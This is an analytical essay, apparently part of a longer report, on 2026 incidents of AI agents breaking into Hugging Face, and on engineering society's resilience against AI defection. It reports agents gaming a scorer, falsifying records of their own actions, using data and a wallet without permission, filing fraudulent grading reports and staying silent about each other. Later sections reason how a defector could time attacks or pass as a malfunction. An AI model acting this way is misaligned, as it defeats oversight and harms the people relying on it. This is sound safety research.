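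Most of the agents wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring them. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The agents soon found a way to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not check the records in that way, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers.

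The break-in resembles coordinated defection in several ways. After one agent showed that a way in worked, participation among agents on the message board rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%, much like the cascades described earlier. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and perhaps unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting people but none did, which weakens the case for expecting AI systems to report each other.

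Unlike the systems in the feared scenario, these agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found no plan to hold power afterwards. The agents held no delegated roles, so they had no essential service to withhold. About 95% of them were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They all began with the same kind of task, so their cooperation is weak evidence that systems from rival companies with different jobs would cooperate. They coordinated through messages, which people could read later. Something outside the group, probably an OpenAI process, seems to have stopped many of them on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

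OpenAI had already received smaller warnings. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and in late June some gained full control of the software store. After the agents' heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused a number of tests, worked on the security problem and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages for each other again. The inadequate repair was the only reason that dealing with a small failure did not prevent a medium-sized one.

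Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. That is an impression, and the remaining distance may be much harder to cover. Cotra's worry that there may never be another warning this clear has better support, because the agents had developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators studied contained small tests of these methods. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but the same methods could mislead people.

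The investigators may also have missed something. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### Other incidents and late discovery

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover three of the latest four, all from June, until August or September. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent of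 the 19 cases, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The people affected by an incident could go months without hearing of it. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

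Outsiders exposed at least one episode before OpenAI disclosed it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public.

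A warning can be wasted if no one finds it in time. If OpenAI had found the June cases in June, it would have had more reason to postpone the July test.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities will stop being a reason for reassurance if the models keep improving. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident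 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found a similar problem with a warning sign that Anthropic had chosen in advance, its early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

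### What people did about the warnings

Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. It also describes a new disclosure framework under which OpenAI began to publish incidents. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports a new process for raising safety problems inside the company.

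OpenAI had paused one internal deployment to build new safeguards. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary from July, praises the company for the pause and for describing it in detail. But it complains that "we have become numb to all this" and that we respond to misalignment only where it causes practical trouble for a planned deployment.

Outside investigators gained more access, though on the companies' terms. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover how training had caused the incident. METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to the training that caused them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted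 investigators to have the powers of the US agency that investigates air crashes, granted by law if companies would not agree.

Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It did have a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not use it. OpenAI had extended its internal monitoring for misbehaviour, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing it. METR reports that they found several new weaknesses.

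Governments and courts have acted more slowly. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incidents on 30 September. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Australia was planning tighter rules that month, but none of these steps yet limits what companies can deploy.

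The warnings seem to have affected deployment much less than testing. By mid-October OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incidents had not kept stronger models from the market. Some customers may have become more cautious, since firms' willingness to let agents change live systems fell in August, just after the break-in, according to Plumb. But in the same month Anthropic began moving away from human approval of its coding agent's actions.

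## Whether engineering for random faults stops deliberate defection

People who get no useful warning of a defection, or who ignore one, would have to rely on services that can survive it. Engineers have good methods for keeping services running when parts break, but most assume that the parts break at random.

Suppose a hospital has mains electricity and a backup generator, and each is out of action on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the hospital has no power on about one day in 10,000. An AI system that ran both supplies could wait until the wards were full of wounded soldiers, cut off both together, and show the repair crew false readings. The hospital could not learn of that risk from its maintenance records.

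### Spare capacity

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires that a grid can lose any one important part, such as a power station or transmission line, without overloading the rest. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) bases the rule on a list of possible losses that operators simulate in advance.

If five power stations can each supply 100 megawatts and customers need 400, the grid can lose any one station and still meet demand. If two stop at once, a quarter of the demand goes unmet. An AI system that runs all five could stop them all at once, so a grid designed to survive the loss of any one station could still have no protection against that system.

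After one part fails, the grid may be unable to withstand another loss until operators adjust it. If parts fail at random about once a month and the adjustment takes half an hour (invented figures), the chance of a second failure in that half hour is about 0.07%. A defecting system could wait for an ordinary failure and then act before operators finished the adjustment.

Operators could prepare for more losses at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million possible groups of three. The EU regulation has a term, "exceptional contingency", for simultaneous losses with a common cause. But no grid could afford enough spare power stations to keep running after losing most of its stations.

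According to Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), the events behind Spain's 2025 blackout went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in blaming the power stations. But an expert panel's report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, also describes several factors that together caused a cascade of disconnections. Red Eléctrica says it had planned that day, as always, on the assumption that every power station would follow the voltage control rules, and that some did not. It does not suggest that they meant to cause a blackout. An operator who assumed that every AI system would do its job would run a similar risk, and some of the systems might also break the rules on purpose.

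### Separately written programs

Spare copies of a program don't protect against its flaws, so engineers sometimes have several teams write different versions and use the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

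The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. Four of the students had made the same subtle mistake about comparing angles, although they had worked separately and the specification had been carefully checked.

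Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these supporters had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that separate versions might be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they were useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They varied the model, the agent software and the programming language, and 48 of 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main run, more than one program failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points, and this mistake appeared in all three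 languages and in programs by models from several developers.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very unreliable program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. The worst groups failed 419 tests, presumably because at least two of their three members had the same fault.

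Knight and Leveson thought that few projects could afford to write all their software two or three times. AI agents make extra versions much cheaper. But if a misaligned model writes all the versions, it could put the same hidden flaw in each.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that different versions of a program fail independently enough for the most dangerous jobs. A failure that happens once in a billion hours would take, on average, about 114,000 years to observe. Even a test that long might reveal nothing about a deliberate defector, because the defector could behave perfectly until the test ended.

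### Agreement among systems when some lie

Byzantine fault tolerance is designed for parts that may do anything, including lie. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which poses a puzzle about generals around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, and the loyal ones must all follow the same plan.

Three generals cannot withstand even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports having received an order to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant has no way to find out which. Lamport and colleagues proved that withstanding f traitors takes at least

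3f + 1

generals. This assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the generals notice if a message is missing.

Ten AI systems can withstand three defectors but not four. Suppose the ten keep copies of a bank's accounts, and a computer requests a balance from them over a network that can delay messages. Three defectors might never reply, so the computer has to decide after seven answers. Up to three of those seven could still be false, because the missing answers might belong to honest systems with slow connections, but at least four would be correct, which is a majority. With four possible defectors, the computer can wait for only six answers, four of which could be false. The bank would need thirteen systems, so that the computer could wait for nine answers and count on at least five being correct.

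In the Byzantine generals problem, signatures that nobody can forge let the loyal generals agree on an order however many of the others are traitors, because a traitor cannot misreport somebody else's order. But if the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants may all carry out the same terrible plan.

The formula also requires people to know the largest number of systems that might defect. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of defecting, the chance that four or more defect is about 1.3%. If all ten are copies that act alike, the chance is 10%, and adding three more copies would satisfy the formula but leave that chance unchanged. The assumption about messages could also fail if AI systems run the network that carries them.

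Byzantine fault tolerance is most useful for protecting records and orders. It would help less with physical work, because if most of the systems that run a port's cranes stop working, agreement among the rest does not get the ships unloaded.

### Random losses and chosen ones

A network can survive many random losses and still be easy for an informed attacker to break. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied networks in which most members have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Removing a random 5% of the members left the average distance between the remaining members unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most connections doubled it.

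They found the same pattern in a map of the internet. Removing 2.5% of its members at random had no effect on the average distance between them, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network began to break into disconnected pieces once they had removed the best-connected 3% or so.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that the real internet does not have this weakness. Its backbone consists of fast routers with few connections each, while routers with many connections sit near the edge, where losing one has only local effects. They built two model networks with the same distribution of connections per router, and the one with a realistic backbone could carry over 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs. Engineers therefore have a strong reason not to build the network with central hubs,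 which would be much easier to break.

Maps of connections can mislead for power grids too, because a failure can overload a distant line. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid with a model that included the physics of power flow. Measures based only on connections were a poor guide to the size of any particular blackout. But the choice of targets still made a large difference. Losing ten random points cut off 20% of demand on average, while losing the ten that carried the most power cut off 72%.

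These criticisms change which parts of the grid we should consider important, but deliberate failure remains at least as dangerous as random failure. AI systems that ran the grid would also know how much power each part carried, which many outside attackers would not. People can use that information before the AI systems do, to decide which parts to protect. Hines and colleagues suggest that protecting the busiest substations is probably good value, and by the same reasoning people should give priority to keeping direct control of those substations.

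### Measures that could help against both

Some measures work whether a failure is accidental or deliberate, because they don't depend on the AI system's cooperation.

The simplest safeguards are physical limits. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what the software commands. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because its makers had replaced hardware safety locks with software. An older model had some of the same software faults, but its hardware locks stopped them from hurting anyone.

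A physical limit doesn't work if people leave it switched off. In 2017, hackers reached the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had a key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. A badly set limit can also cause failures. According to Red Eléctrica, some Spanish power stations disconnected to protect themselves while the voltage was still within the permitted range, which helped start the blackout. Physical limits also can't force an AI system to keep a generator running, though they can stop it from wrecking the generator.

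Human-held authority has the same weakness against refusal, since a person with a key can shut a plant down more easily than run it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives two examples of such authority. People would keep a physical way to shut down every large energy source, and restarting one would take two people on site. Robots would need regular permission from equipment that people control, with the check built into their hardware. The permission requirement could make accidents worse, because if the office that issued permissions lost power for two days, every delivery robot and automated ambulance might stop. Whoever held the keys could also misuse them, and people who approved nearly every request would not be exercising any useful authority.

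Offline records are cheap to store, but staff must practise restoring from them, and a company that makes weekly copies loses three or four days of work on average when it restores one. Offline records help against a patient defector only if some copies are older than the damage. If an AI system has been altering a hospital's records for 60 days and the hospital deletes its backups after 30, every remaining copy contains altered records. Keeping a few very old copies solves that problem, but restoring from one loses more work.

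Stocks lengthen buffer time whatever the cause of the failure. International Energy Agency members that are net oil importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. As a rough estimate for food, if ten million people each need $5 worth a day, a 30-day stock would cost $1.5 billion to buy. At 5% interest, financing it would cost $75 million a year, or $7.50 per person, plus storage and spoilage. Gruetzemacher regards food as probably the easiest place to start and says that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Ordinary stockpiling does have a long record, as Switzerland and Finland have held emergency grain for decades. People must be able to get the food without the AI systems that run the warehouses. Stocks can do little for electricity, which is expensive to store for more than a few hours.

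Stocks give people time, which they can use to run processes by hand if they have practised. In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Staff kept many of its plants running by hand from printed orders, and some retired workers came back to help. The attack still cost about $70 million, much of it in lost production. Regular drills reduce output and can cause accidents, so a company has reason to practise only on the processes it could not stop safely. Manual skills also don't help if defecting machines keep people out of the plant.

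Buying from several suppliers makes refusal by one much less serious, as the Pentagon concluded after relying solely on Claude. This helps less when the suppliers' models share flaws or run in the same data centres. Separating the infrastructure is expensive. After its 2022 outage, Rogers estimated that splitting its mobile and internet networks would cost at least 250 million Canadian dollars.

Using more suppliers can make seizure more likely. Suppose a port uses AI systems from five suppliers, and each system has an independent 1% chance of defecting. The chance that at least one defects is about 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single system. If each system runs a fifth of the port, a defector can take only that fifth, but if all five have access to every crane, any one could take the whole port.

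Slower delegation works against every kind of failure, because AI systems cannot withhold or seize work that people still do themselves. But it gives up whatever the AI would have done better. A grid operator that waited five years to use a good AI dispatcher might have more ordinary blackouts, and some of those could kill people. A company or country that waited alone might also fall behind its rivals. Limiting the delay to a few roles, such as cloud operations and the monitoring of other AI systems, would keep most of the benefits of AI while protecting the jobs with the most leverage.

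### What European law requires of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers computer system failures from any cause, so it applies to AI even though lawmakers were mainly concerned with cyberattacks and outages. Most firms must test their continuity plans every year and restore backups on systems kept separate from the originals. They must also have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. The most important firms must hire testers to attack their live systems at least once every three years.

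These rules address several of the problems that deliberate defection poses. A firm that writes a serious exit plan has to estimate how long replacing an AI supplier would take, and one that hires attackers learns how well its backups withstand a deliberate attack. The act also makes firms report their suppliers to regulators, who can then see how many banks depend on the same company.

European regulators can inspect the suppliers they designate as critical and fine those that don't cooperate up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

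The act does not require a bank to be able to work without AI. A bank's exit plan can be to move to another AI supplier, and a hundred banks could all plan to move to the same one. Power companies, hospitals and telephone networks fall under other rules, so a bank could meet every requirement and still lose electricity.

### Plans for responding to a loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists incident response and resilience among its research priorities and acknowledges gaps in putting them into practice. Gruetzemacher's paper is one of the more detailed attempts to fill those gaps. It distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control.

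For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a steep fall. For deliberate resistance, he proposes that people first isolate particular systems, then shut down data centres and networks, and as a last resort switch off power and other critical infrastructure. They would keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone, because a hidden copy might otherwise start up again when the network came back.

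This is the right distinction, but someone has to decide which response applies, and Gruetzemacher leaves detecting and verifying such incidents to others. A defecting system could make its actions look like a malfunction so that people would reset the breaker and put it back to work.

Resilience makes it easier to be careful when nobody knows whether a system malfunctioned or defected. Suppose that switching a system back on immediately after an unexplained failure does no damage if it malfunctioned but 1,000 units of damage if it defected. Keeping it off for a week of checks would reveal a defection but does 100 units of damage, so the checks are worthwhile if the chance of defection is above 10%. If stockpiles and manual crews reduce the damage from that week to 20 units, the threshold falls to 2%. Gruetzemacher makes the related point that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if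 they know the public can survive it.

He also argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, and that people could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. This is plausible for a breaker inside one company. But he gives no figures for the cost of making a whole country able to survive a shutdown, and he admits that his most drastic measures could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. If systems defected in several countries, governments would also have to act together, and he does not explain how to arrange that.

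### Making defection a worse bet

Resilience can deter AI systems from defecting as well as help people recover if they do. Suppose again that a system defects only if it sees more than a 25% chance of success. If better preparation cuts its estimate from 30% to 20%, it should stay loyal. People still could not count on recovering from an attempt, since one in five would succeed, but this system would no longer make one. Its loyalty would also make success look less likely to other systems considering defection.

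Preparation lowers the payoff of a refusal as well, because people lose less each day.

Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument and adds that the threat of a shutdown must be credible, which it isn't if everyone knows that a shutdown would starve the country. But he notes that a system expecting replacement may take large risks anyway. A more patient system might wait until people had let their stocks run down and stopped holding drills. Companies might also treat good backups as a reason to hand more work to AI, and so lose the safety the backups had added. Resilience is therefore a better deterrent if people also limit delegation in the most important roles.

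The ratings in the table are judgements of how much each measure would help if people put it in place beforehand and maintained it.

| Measure | Shared malfunction | Refusal | Seizure | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity (N-1) | Low | Low | Low | The same AI may run the spare |
| Separately written programs that vote | Medium | Low | Medium | Shared mistakes can win the vote |
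| Byzantine fault tolerance | Medium | Low | Medium | Fails if a third or more defect |
| Extra protection for the busiest parts | Medium | Low | Medium | People must know which parts those are |
| Physical limits on equipment | High | Low | Medium | Lost performance and needless shutdowns |
| Human-held authority | Medium | Low | High | Delay, and misuse by whoever holds it |
| Offline records | High | Medium | Medium | Loss of recent work |
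| Stocks | High | High | Medium | Storage, and little help with electricity |
| Practised manual operation | High | High | Medium | Staff time and lost output |
| Several suppliers | Medium | Medium | Low | Shared flaws, and more systems that could defect |
| Slower delegation in critical roles | High | High | High | Lost benefits of AI, and pressure from rivals |
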